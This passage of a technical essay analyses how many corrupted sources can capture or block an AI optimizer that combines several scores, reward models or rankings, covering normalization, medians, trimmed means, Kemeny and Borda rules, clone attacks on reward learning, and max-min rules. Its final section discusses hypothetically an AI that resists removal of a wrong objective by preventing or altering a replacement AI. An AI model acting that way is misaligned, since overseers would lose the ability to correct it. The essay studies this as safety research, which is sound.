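In one of their cases, Sophie could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth 10 billion saved lives, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If all possible options set the scale, the difference between lying and telling the truth spans the absolutist theory's entire range. For a family of four, the difference is at most four ten-billionths of the utilitarian range. The threshold g/(1 + g) is then also about four ten-billionths. MacAskill and colleagues note that Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism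 were only 0.000001%, which is at least 25 times the threshold.

They prefer *variance voting*, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation so that every theory's scores have the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. One argument for this method is that a theory has no influence if it gives every option the same score, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from doing that.

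Moral theories don't adjust their scores in order to win, but a corrupted source can. Suppose there are N options, and the source gives the target 1 and all the others 0. Its scores have a mean of 1/N and a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/N. The target is therefore √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean:

(1 − 1/N) ÷ (√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

No source can give an option a score above √(N − 1). After normalization, a source's scores for the N options add up to 0 and their squares add up to N. If an option scores z, the other N − 1 scores add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(N − 1). Then z² + z²/(N − 1) can't exceed N, so z² can't exceed N − 1.

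With about a million options, the corrupted source gives its target a score of 1,000 standard deviations. If each of 99 honest sources scores its top option five standard deviations above the target, their combined preference is only 495. If each gap were ten, the total would be 990, and the corrupted source would still win. A gap of ten is already about as large as an honest source is likely to produce. If its scores for a million options follow a bell curve, its best option is usually about five standard deviations above the average and its worst about five below. One source in 100 can therefore outweigh almost any preference the others are likely to have.

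Under range normalization, the same source could add only 1 to its target. A preference of five standard deviations would be about half of each honest source's range, so capture would take about a third of the sources. Variance normalization is safe with few options but protects less as their number grows. Against an honest preference of five standard deviations, one corrupted source can capture a panel of 100 once there are about 245,000 options, and a panel of five once there are about 400.

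Variance normalization also depends on how the designer counts options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options and two theories, each with a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence after rescaling, although nothing that matters has changed. They fix this by giving every option a size and dividing that size when an option splits.

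This solves the splitting problem but doesn't stop a source from singling out its target. If the target takes up a share μ of the total size, the source can put it √((1 − μ)/μ) standard deviations above the mean. This distance matches the earlier result when μ = 1/N and grows without limit as μ shrinks. One corrupted source is therefore enough if the target is small enough, as it was with unlimited scores.

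Baker accepts that normalization prevents fanaticism but thinks this doesn't justify hiding real differences in stakes. Suppose someone is torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in need and Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on a film character, which advises everyone to take it easy. What this person does matters far more if Singer is right than if Dudeism is, but normalization gives the two views equal weight. Similarly, an honest source that had spotted a serious danger would have no more influence than one with a mild preference. With a long list of options, variance normalization doesn't even prevent fanaticism, because a theory that singles out one option can still dominate.

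### Limiting each voter's influence

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed a voting method called Mehestan that handles both differences in scale and corruption. It is meant for online platforms, where each person scores only a small fraction of the options and people use scores very differently. Normalizing each voter separately can then distort the result even if everyone agrees. Suppose the true scores of four options are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters see only the first three options, and half see only the last three. Rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then averaging them gives 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1. The middle gap should be twice as large as the outer ones but comes out four times as large.

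Mehestan has four steps:

1. It stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It compares each voter with everyone who scored some of the same options. If another voter's gaps between those options are twice as large, that counts as a vote for doubling the first voter's scale. An average that limits each vote's effect then sets the scale.
3. It shifts each voter's scores up or down by a similar procedure.
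4. It combines the rescaled scores of each option with a modified median.

The modified median is the number z that minimizes z²/(2L) + Σᵢ|z − θᵢ|, where the θᵢ are the voters' rescaled scores and L is a limit that the designer chooses. The second term alone would give the ordinary median, and the first pulls the result toward 0. Setting the slope to zero gives z = L × (number of voters above z − number below), unless z equals someone's score. Each voter can therefore move the result by at most L, however extreme their score. Mehestan uses L/7 in each step so that a voter's total effect across all steps stays at most L.

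The guarantee is that F malicious voters can move any option's final score by at most F·L. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median provides this, because a single malicious voter can set the result for an option that almost no honest person has scored.

F malicious voters can lower one option's score by at most F·L and raise another's by the same amount, so they can't reverse a gap larger than 2FL. But with h honest voters, the last step can't produce scores beyond hL/7 in either direction, so no gap can exceed 2hL/7. The guarantee can therefore rule out capture only when there are more than seven honest voters for every malicious one. It doesn't cover a panel of five sources with one corrupted, although the method may do better in practice than in the worst case.

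Mehestan's accuracy guarantee also requires many voters. If all voters agree apart from their scales, and every two voters have scored at least one pair of options in common, Mehestan recovers their shared preferences once each option has more than (8/L) × (largest gap/smallest gap)² voters. The gaps are the nonzero differences between the options' true scores. In the four-option example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 voters per option. Halving L, which limits each voter's influence further, doubles this number. Running time can also grow with the square of the number of voters times the square of the number of options.

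Allouah and colleagues ran simulations with 300 options and 150 honest voters, far fewer than the guarantee requires. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody was malicious. They then added malicious voters who all submitted the same set of random scores, covering every option, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the options. Mehestan withstood this attack better with L at 0.1 than with no limit on L, where it did poorly because the malicious voters could manipulate the rescaling of everyone else's scores.

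## How many does it take against a median or a trimmed mean?

Mehestan limits how far voters can move its median because most of them score only a few options. If every source scores every option, an ordinary median keeps a corrupted minority from pushing any combined score outside the range of the honest scores. But a minority may still capture the optimizer, because a harmful plan can win with a combined score well inside that range.

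### The condition for a median

To derive the exact condition, suppose the adversary controls m of n = 2k + 1 sources, where m is at most k. The median is then the (k + 1)-th lowest score. The corrupted sources give the target the highest score allowed and every rival the lowest.

The target's m corrupted scores are the highest on its list, so its median, the (k + 1)-th lowest score overall, is also the (k + 1)-th lowest honest score. A rival's m corrupted scores are the lowest on its list, so its median is the (k + 1 − m)-th lowest honest score. The adversary captures the optimizer if the target's median is higher than every rival's.

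With 101 sources, 20 of them corrupted, each option has 81 honest scores. The target's median is the 51st lowest of its honest scores, and each rival's is the 31st lowest. The median of the honest scores alone would be the 41st, so the attack moves each median by ten places. In general, m corrupted sources move it by m/2 places.

Designers of computer networks use a similar measure when machines must agree on a number but some may report false values. When f machines are corrupted and messages arrive promptly, the protocol in *A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (2023) agrees on a time within f/2 (rounded up) places of the honest median. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the guarantee weakens to f places. *SENATE* (2018) also gives the weaker guarantee, with f replaced by the largest number of faulty machines the protocol tolerates.

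If the adversary controls k sources, one short of a majority, k + 1 honest scores remain for each option. The adversary can then make the target's median equal its highest honest score and each rival's median equal its lowest. Capturing the median therefore requires a majority only if some rival's lowest honest score is higher than the target's highest. The running example meets this condition, since no honest source scores the good plan below 6 or the harmful plan above 2.

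One corrupted source in five can make the median favor a harmful plan even when every honest source prefers the good one. Suppose four honest sources score the good plan 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each scores the harmful plan one point lower. A corrupted source can then raise the harmful plan's median to 5 and lower the good plan's to 4. This is possible because the honest sources disagree about the level of the scores.

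### How much honest disagreement costs

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) proves the closest published result. Its example is a researcher who wants to join the university department with the highest median salary but has survey data in which some answers are wrong. If a share ε of one department's data is arbitrary, the median can move as far as the 1/(2(1 − ε)) and (1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)) quantiles of the honest data, but no further. With ε at 20%, these are the 62.5th and 37.5th percentiles. In a small panel with 81 honest scores, the corresponding limits are the 51st and 31st of those scores.

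Altschuler and colleagues define the "effective gap" between two departments as the difference between their true medians, minus the most that contamination could move each median. Unless this gap is positive, Pat can't tell which department pays better, even with unlimited data. They also explain why Pat shouldn't use the mean. If salaries run from zero to a million dollars, contaminating 10% of the data can move the mean by roughly $100,000, while the median moves much less if most salaries are close to the middle.

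The same comparison works for objectives. Suppose the honest scores for each option follow a bell curve, and the centers of the good plan's curve and the harmful plan's curve are d standard deviations apart. The two medians meet once each has moved d/2. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its center, this happens when 1/(2(1 − ε)) = Φ(d/2), which gives

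ε = 1 − 1/(2Φ(d/2)).

The table applies this to a large panel that scores from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of one point, and compares the result with the threshold for a mean.

| Honest gap between the plans | Share needed to capture a mean | Share needed to capture a median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5% | 16% |
| 1 point | 9% | 28% |
| 2 points | 17% | 41% |
| 4 points | 29% | 49% |

The median does better because its threshold depends on the gap relative to the spread of the honest scores, while the mean's depends on the gap relative to the whole scale. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves a matching bound for data of this kind. The median's error is proportional to the spread of the honest data, and it grows only as the square root of a logarithm as the corrupted share approaches one half. Because the error grows so slowly, a gap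 of four standard deviations is enough to bring the threshold close to a majority.

These figures assume that the adversary controls a random set of sources. An adversary who can choose its sources will take over those that would have scored the good plan highest. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives the limits for both cases. With 20% corruption, an adversary who can't choose can move the median to the 62.5th percentile of the honest distribution at most, and one who can choose can move it to the 70th. For a gap of one standard deviation, choosing sources could lower the threshold from 28% to about 19%, if the sources that score the good plan highest also score the harmful plan lowest.

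The median isn't always safer than the mean. Suppose 51 sources score the good plan 10 and the harmful plan 2, and another 50, which are stricter, score them 1 and 0. All 101 prefer the good plan. If the adversary takes over one of the 51, the good plan has one score of 0, fifty of 1 and fifty of 10, so its median falls from 10 to 1. The harmful plan has fifty scores of 0, fifty of 2 and one of 10, so its median is 2, and it wins. Capturing the mean would take 26 sources. One is enough for the median because the panel is split almost evenly between high and low scores for the good plan, so changing a single score can move the median from one group to the other.

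### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean drops the t highest and t lowest scores for each option and averages the remaining n − 2t. If m is at most t, this removes every corrupted score at either extreme. The target's combined score is then the average of its honest scores from the (t + 1)-th lowest to the (n − t)-th lowest. A rival's is the average of the same number of honest scores, starting m places lower. The adversary wins if the target's average is higher than every rival's. With 101 sources, 20 of them corrupted, and t = 20, the target gets the average of its 21st to 81st lowest honest scores, and each rival gets the average of its 1st to 61st.

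If m is greater than t, m − t corrupted scores remain after trimming for each option. One is enough for capture unless scores are limited, in which case the remaining corrupted scores have only the influence they would have in an ordinary mean of n − 2t scores. When scores are limited and the honest sources agree exactly, with a gap that is a share g of the scale, capture takes more than t + (n − 2t)·g/(1 + g) corrupted sources. For 101 sources, a gap of a tenth of the scale and t = 20, capture takes 26 corrupted sources, compared with 10 for the mean and 51 for the median.

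In the running example, trimming one score at each end gives these results:

| Corrupted sources | Good plan, median | Harmful plan, median | Good plan, trimmed mean | Harmful plan, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.33 | 7.33 |

Both rules withstand two corrupted sources and fail with three, but the trimmed mean withstands two only narrowly. If the adversary corrupted sources 1 and 3 instead of 4 and 5, both plans would score 4.33 under the trimmed mean, and a cautious designer counts a tie as a loss. With a default fixed at 5, two corrupted sources are also enough to stop the trimmed mean from choosing the good plan, which scores only 4.67, compared with 7 under the median.

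A designer might still prefer trimming if they want the honest mean. Researchers who study machine learning with unreliable participants use a coefficient κ to measure how closely a rule approximates that mean. A rule has coefficient κ if its squared distance from the honest mean is never more than κ times the variance of the honest values. With f corrupted values out of n, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the median achieves κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² and that no rule can get below f/(n − 2f). *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives a κ of 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the trimmed mean.

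With one corrupted source among 101, these formulas give about 4.1 for the median and 0.06 for the trimmed mean. The median's coefficient stays large because lopsided scores can put the median far from the mean even when no source is corrupted. With two corrupted sources out of five, both formulas give 36. They should agree here, because trimming two scores from each end of five leaves only the median.

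### What the median gives up

As the example with outcomes A, B, C and D showed, an optimizer that maximizes the expected median can reject a lottery that every source prefers. This can happen only with lotteries, because if two outcomes are certain and every source scores one above the other, that one also has the higher median score.

The designer could instead have each source score the lottery as a whole, and take the median of those scores. All three sources give the lottery an expected score of about 3.3, so its median is also about 3.3 and it beats D, which has a median of 1. But A, B and C each have a median score of 0, so whichever one the lottery produces, the optimizer will then prefer D and would even accept a small loss to swap.

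A median also ignores how strongly a minority objects. Suppose 51 sources score a plan 6, the other 50 score it 0, and all of them score the default 5. The plan wins with a median of 6, although nearly half the sources gave it the lowest possible score. With a mean, the plan would score about 3 and the default would win. A designer who sees only the scores can't tell an honest minority that has noticed a disaster from a corrupted minority that has invented one, so a rule that ignores corrupted minorities will also ignore honest ones.

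### Combining parameters instead of scores

The rules so far combine scores separately for each option. If all the sources are reward models with the same internal form, a designer could instead take the median of each parameter and build a single model from those medians.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a median to discourage labelers from lying. They assume each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an output. Their method estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median of each weight across labelers, and picks the behavior that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. They show averaging is much more fragile. In their example, a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else gets their way by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including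 that labeler, cares about.

The guarantees for their method require that the AI can set the average level of every feature independently. Without an assumption like this, they prove that any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. The guarantees also concern labelers who lie to get an outcome they prefer, a narrower threat than an adversary who controls several labelers at once.

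Real plans usually change several features together, and a median of parameters can then rank a plan below doing nothing when every model ranks it above, even if no model is corrupted. Suppose three models each give a weight of 3 to a different benefit, 0 to the other two benefits, and −1 to cost. A plan that delivers one unit of every benefit for one unit of cost gets 3 − 1 = 2 from each model. But the median weight of every benefit is 0, and the median weight of cost is −1. The combined model therefore gives the plan −1 and ranks it below doing nothing, which scores 0. Taking the median of the three models' scores instead would give the plan 2.

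Ordinary reward learning can fail in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that when a reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. For neural reward models, the median of the parameters may also be meaningless, because two networks can compute identical scores with their internal units in a different order.

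Errors also accumulate across parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) shows that the error guarantee for a parameter-by-parameter median worsens with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is 100 times weaker for 10,000 parameters than for one. This depends on how error is measured. The guarantee in *Fixing by Mixing*, which compares squared errors with variances, does not include this square-root factor.

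The *geometric median* avoids the problem under both yardsticks. It treats each source's numbers as the coordinates of a point and finds the place with the smallest total distance to all the points. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls toward their own point with the same force, however far away it is. Even a colluding minority can't move it wherever they like, as they could with an average.

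It does reward lying, however. In a simple example, a voter gets about 13% closer to their goal by misreporting it, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this advantage has no general upper limit. The most effective lies move a voter's report toward the issues on which the others are already most divided. If everyone lied this way, the vote might ignore all other issues.

A designer could also take the geometric median of the scores themselves, with one dimension per option. If source i reports the list of scores sᵢ and is at a nonzero distance dᵢ from the result z, then z satisfies Σ(sᵢ − z)/dᵢ = 0. Rearranging gives z = Σ(sᵢ/dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/dᵢ), a weighted average of the sources. By Harsanyi's theorem, such an average never rejects a gamble that every source prefers.

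With a long list of options, though, a single source can capture it. Suppose 99 honest sources score N options, and their scores for each option vary independently around the average with a standard deviation of one point. Every honest source is then about √N points from the average. One corrupted source reports the honest average for every option except its target, which it scores five points higher. At that position, each honest source pulls with a force of 1, but only about 5/√(N + 25) of that force acts against the target's score. The rest points in all directions and cancels out, leaving a combined pull of 99 × 5/√(N + 25). Once N reaches about 245,000, this pull is no more than 1, and the corrupted source can hold the result at its own scores. One source in 100 could defeat variance normalization at the same number of options. The corrupted source also looks more typical than any honest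 one, since it differs from the average only on its target.

### Rankings

Many of the median's failures happen when sources rank the options in the same order but score them on different parts of the scale. A designer can remove this disagreement by keeping only the rankings. In the divided panel of 101 sources, one corrupted source was enough to capture the median, even though every honest source ranks the good plan above the harmful one. If the optimizer compares the two plans by majority vote, capturing it takes 51 corrupted sources.

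Suppose a share p of the honest sources prefers the good plan to a given rival. The good plan wins the vote between them if p(n − m) is more than n/2, or equivalently if the corrupted fraction ε is less than 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is one half when the honest sources are unanimous. It falls to 44% if 90% of them prefer the good plan, to a third if 75% do, and to 17% if 60% do. A good plan that wins this vote against every rival is a *Condorcet winner*, and many voting rules always choose one when it exists.

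There may be no option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If one source ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The aggregation rule has to break this cycle somewhere, and an adversary can exploit that.

The *Kemeny* rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the sources on the fewest pairs in total. Take 100 sources, 34 of them corrupted, and three plans: a good one, a harmful one and a third that divides opinion. Of the 66 honest sources, 33 rank the third plan first, the good plan second and the harmful plan last. The other 33 rank the good plan first, the harmful plan second and the third plan last. The corrupted sources rank the harmful plan first, the third plan second and the good plan last. The votes are then:

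- good plan over harmful plan, 66 to 34
- harmful plan over third plan, 67 to 33
- third plan over good plan, 67 to 33

Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest of these majorities, which is the only one that all the honest sources support. The resulting ranking puts the harmful plan first. It agrees with the sources on 168 pairwise comparisons, compared with 166 for the next best rankings. Just over a third of the sources have captured the rule, although every honest source prefers the good plan to the harmful one.

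*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) studies the same kind of attack in large elections. It proves that below a critical level of agreement among the voters, a coalition can very probably change the winner under Kemeny's rule by misreporting its preferences. In the proof for two other rules that elect Condorcet winners, Baldwin's and Nanson's, voters who prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1 cast false ballots that rank candidate 1 last, below candidates they may strongly dislike.

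The protocol in *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (2018) prevents the worst of this when fewer than a third of the voters are corrupted, because if all the honest voters rank one option above another, the final ranking does too. Another way to handle a cycle is to choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, whose probabilities are set so that no other lottery would beat them on average in a majority vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. In the example with 34 corrupted sources, the harmful plan would get a probability of 34%.

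How much of a ranking an adversary can change depends heavily on the honest votes, as the breakdown functions for Kemeny's rule showed. Goibert and colleagues also compared Kemeny's rule with Borda's rule, described below, and with a third method, and found that none of the three was the most robust at every level of damage. They propose allowing ties. Their algorithm takes an ordinary consensus ranking and merges options that the voters find hard to separate, so that a small attack can't reverse them. In their experiments, this made the consensus more robust without making it less accurate, but an optimizer would still need a way to choose among options tied for first place.

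Rankings can also be trimmed. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) calls a ranking deep if it is close on average to the others, and discards the shallowest ones until no majority cycles remain. A corrupted source that reverses the whole order would be among the first discarded, but one that copies the consensus and moves only its target would probably be kept.

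The strongest guarantee for rankings comes from Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*. They assume that each honest ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and that its probability shrinks by a factor φ for every pair of options it misorders. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking most likely to have produced the votes, but Liu and Moitra warn that a single outlier can usually distort this kind of estimate badly. Their method tolerates a corrupted fraction ε of up to 10% of voters, even if those voters see all the honest votes and collude. Its error, measured by how far options move from their true places, is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε)/(1 − φ), regardless of the number of options.

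With 5% corruption and φ = 0.99, this comes to about 15 places. Corrupted voters could still rearrange plans near the top, but they couldn't lift one from thousandth place to first. That suits a designer who mainly fears plans that honest sources rank very low. But the method needs roughly (n/ε)² voters for n options and a corrupted fraction ε, which is 4 million for 100 options and 5% corruption, before further logarithmic factors. The honest voters must also differ only by random noise around one shared ranking, which is unlikely if they have different values.

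### Near-duplicate options

Borda's rule is simpler than Kemeny's. Each source gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the option with the most points wins. This amounts to averaging positions, so it has the mean's weakness, and the number of options determines how far one source can move an option's average. An adversary who can add options to the list can therefore give each corrupted source more influence without corrupting more sources.

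Suppose the adversary adds c near-copies of the harmful plan. Honest sources rank the good plan first, the harmful plan second and the copies below it. Corrupted sources rank the harmful plan first, the copies next and the good plan last. An honest source gives the good plan one more point than the harmful plan, while a corrupted source gives the harmful plan c + 1 more points than the good plan. The harmful plan wins if ε(c + 1) is greater than 1 − ε, so the adversary needs a share ε greater than 1/(c + 2). Without copies, this threshold is half the sources. With one copy it is a third, with eight it is a tenth, and with 98 it is one source in 100. Under a majority vote between each pair of plans, the copies would make no difference here, because the good plan would beat each one until half the sources were corrupted.

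This matters for AI because the standard way of training a reward model ranks options much as Borda's rule does. The model learns scores from annotators' choices between pairs of responses, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scored response is to win. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the model can give each response any score, the best-fitting scores predict each response's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they win, which is Borda's order. Some developers first reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label. The trained model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise contests they win, which is a different rule, Copeland's.

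Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning isn't robust to near-copies. Adding a new response can change the scores substantially, however similar it is to an existing one. They demonstrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the reward model scored descriptions about art highest, although the annotators' preferences hadn't changed.

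This can happen without an attack, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues mention accidental repetition alongside deliberate manipulation. But they designed the Paris example to show the effect, and say it doesn't establish how common the problem is in practice.

The solution is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if the possible responses form a square and the data contain three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of a corner with weight 0.375 splits most of that weight between the original and the copy, and barely changes the other weights. With this weighting, the scores in the Paris example stayed roughly the same after the near-copies were added.

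The weights depend on how the designer measures the distance between two responses. In the Paris example, this meant comparing lists of numbers that another language model computed from the text. Halpern and colleagues point out that the designer no longer has to find duplicates but must instead decide which responses count as close. An adversary who could write copies with the same meaning but a large measured distance between them would regain much of the advantage.

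## Is it safer to heed the most pessimistic source?

A designer who fears harmful plans more than missed opportunities might use *max-min*, which rates each option by the lowest score any source gives it and picks the option with the highest rating. To raise a harmful plan's lowest score, an adversary has to corrupt every source that scores it low. In the running example, even corrupting four of the five sources can't raise the harmful plan's lowest score above 2, because the remaining honest source scores it 1 or 2.

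Lowering the other options is much easier. Corrupting source 5 alone has this effect:

| Option | Lowest score, all honest | Lowest score, source 5 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 6 | 0 |
| Default, if scored | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful plan | 1 | 1 |

The harmful plan wins, although its own lowest score hasn't changed. In the same example, capturing the mean takes two corrupted sources, and capturing the median takes three.

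### Protecting the default

The designer can prevent this by shifting every source's scores so that the default always gets 0, and allowing only options with a combined score above 0. In the running example, this means subtracting 5 from every honest score and letting scores run from −5 to 5. If source 5 is corrupted, the good plan's lowest score is −5 and the harmful plan's is −4. Neither is above 0, so the optimizer falls back on the default, and the attack blocks the good plan without getting the harmful one chosen.

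With a protected default, nobody can capture max-min without corrupting every source, because one honest source can rule out a plan by scoring it below 0. The honest sources don't have to agree. Whatever plan the optimizer chooses, every honest source prefers it to the default.

The drawback of heeding the most pessimistic source is that any source can veto a plan. A corrupted source can block every good plan, or all but one. Blocking all but one effectively determines the choice, and the plan it leaves can be one that is barely better than the default.

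Honest mistakes can block plans too. If each source wrongly rejects a given good plan 5% of the time, independently of the others, five sources will all accept it about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but 100 sources will all accept it only about 0.6% of the time. Adding sources to a max-min panel makes the optimizer harder to capture but less likely to do anything useful.

### Requiring more than one veto

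The *j-th lowest rule* is less strict. It ranks options by their j-th lowest score, so j = 1 gives max-min and the middle j gives the median. With the default at 0, an option is allowed only if at least n − j + 1 of the n sources score it above 0.

If all honest sources agree about which options beat the default, they all reject a harmful plan, so the adversary must supply all n − j + 1 approvals the plan needs. That many corrupted sources are also enough. If they all give the plan the highest score allowed, only the j − 1 honest scores can be lower, so the plan's j-th lowest score is the highest allowed and other options can at best tie.

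To block the optimizer, the adversary must bring the j-th lowest score of every good plan down to 0 or below. The honest scores for these plans are all above 0, so this takes j corrupted sources. Capturing the optimizer takes n − j + 1, so the two thresholds add up to n + 1, and raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

This tradeoff ends at the median. When j is above the median, capture takes fewer than j sources. Capturing an optimizer also blocks it, so both thresholds are n − j + 1 and fall together as j rises.

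Protecting the default matters most for the strictest rules. Suppose that sources can score the default like any other option and that scores have no limits. An adversary who corrupts j sources can then lower every rival's j-th lowest score without limit, and one who corrupts n − j + 1 can raise the target's without limit. Either is enough for capture, so the threshold is the smaller of j and n − j + 1. With fewer corrupted sources, capture is possible only if, as with the median, the honest ranges for good and harmful plans overlap. If they don't, the median has the highest threshold of any j-th lowest rule.

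For five sources, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Approvals needed | To block, default protected | To capture, default protected | To capture, default unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score (max-min) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Second lowest | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third lowest (median) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth lowest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In larger panels, a designer can trade a little protection against capture for much more protection against blocking. With 100 sources and j = 11, a good plan survives up to ten rejections. If each source wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, the plan passes about 99% of the time, compared with 0.6% under max-min. Capture still takes 90 corrupted sources, provided honest sources never approve a harmful plan by mistake.

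### Minimax as a low-impact rule

Alignment researchers have considered max-min, which they often call minimax, as a way to build a low-impact AI. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes the aim as a powerful AI that won't change the world extensively even if someone gives it a dangerous goal. In the forum post *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, a designer doesn't know the right utility function but can list a set that contains it. The designer shifts each function so that its expected utility is 0 if the AI shuts down immediately. The AI then picks the policy with the highest minimum expected utility across the set. Shutting down guarantees a minimum of 0, so the AI acts only if doing so has an expected utility of at least 0 under every function in the set.

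According to the post, this AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. If the set contains both a function v and its opposite, −v, any plan that raises one lowers the other. An adversary who controls one source can therefore block the AI by copying an honest source and reversing its signs, without knowing anything about the available plans.

The guarantee covers expected utility, so it depends on what the AI knows. An AI that doesn't know which of two possible universes it is in might sacrifice one utility function in the first and another in the second, because both gain in expectation. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the AI everything they know about their own universe, and according to the post, they probably couldn't write all of it down.

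The AI also has to estimate how the world would go without it, including the chance that people would later build a safe AI. This estimate is a weak point in any protected default. No source can change it, but if something else made shutting down look worse than it is, every source would compare plans with a baseline that was too low, and all of them might approve a harmful plan.

An AI that uses max-min can sometimes learn which function is right. In the post's example, one outcome scores 5 under function v₁ and 0 under v₂, another scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 under both. Without further evidence, max-min picks the compromise. But if the AI will see a signal that points to the right function 75% of the time, following the signal gives an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right, so the AI prefers this to the compromise. This conflicts with the safety guarantee,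 because once the AI has all the information that the guarantee requires, it may learn nothing new from later observations about which function is right.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies max-min to an AI's beliefs about the world instead of its objectives. Its idealized agent keeps the most probable models of the world, enough to cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who chooses an action on its behalf. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case, and it always defers when that worst-case reward is zero.

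"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often. If the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, it is also very unlikely to cause any event of a broad, pre-chosen class that has never happened before, even if the designers couldn't describe the event in advance. Both results assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and running the agent would take an impractical amount of computing power.

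Two features of this design would help someone who combines objectives. A mentor is a more useful default than doing nothing, so blocking does less damage. Ignoring the least probable 5% of models also removes their vetoes, whereas the j-th lowest rule ignores the harshest scores regardless of source. However, experience can refute a pessimistic model of the world but not a utility function that gives every plan a low score. A model that predicts no reward loses probability if the agent keeps receiving some.

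Cohen and Hutter also mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Developers who take the lowest score from several reward models have also had mixed results.

### The Ensemble Stability problem

A commenter on the minimax post connected it to what a group in Boston had been calling the *Ensemble Stability* problem. The problem is how designers can stop an AI with several utility functions, some of which may be incorrect, from sacrificing the other values for the incorrect ones. The commenter thought max-min was a step in the right direction but saw two remaining difficulties.

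An AI that follows max-min may resist the removal of a wrong objective. Suppose the AI predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a new AI without that objective. The wrong objective would do badly under the new AI, and max-min gives the most weight to whichever objective is doing worst. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent people from building the new AI, or to alter the new AI so that it keeps the mistake.

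The reply was that the status quo already includes people building the new AI. Every function gives this future a 0, so the wrong objective doesn't start with a lower score. If an honest function in the set scores higher with the new AI, preventing the new AI's creation would push that function below 0, which max-min wouldn't allow. By the reply's own account, this protection fails if the new AI's values aren't represented in the original set. This matters because people often replace an objective after discovering something that none of the old ones captured. The existing AI could also look for changes to the new AI that preserve the mistake without pushing any honest function below 0.

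The minimax post considers adding a main objective u with a small weight ε, so that the AI does something useful while still respecting the minimum. This makes shutdown less reliable. If the AI has lowered some functions while pursuing u and then learns that u was wrong, its best step may be to raise the lowest functions rather than to stop. Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, suggests a different remedy, having the AI combine its present and future utility functions so that it has less reason to prevent people from changing its goals.

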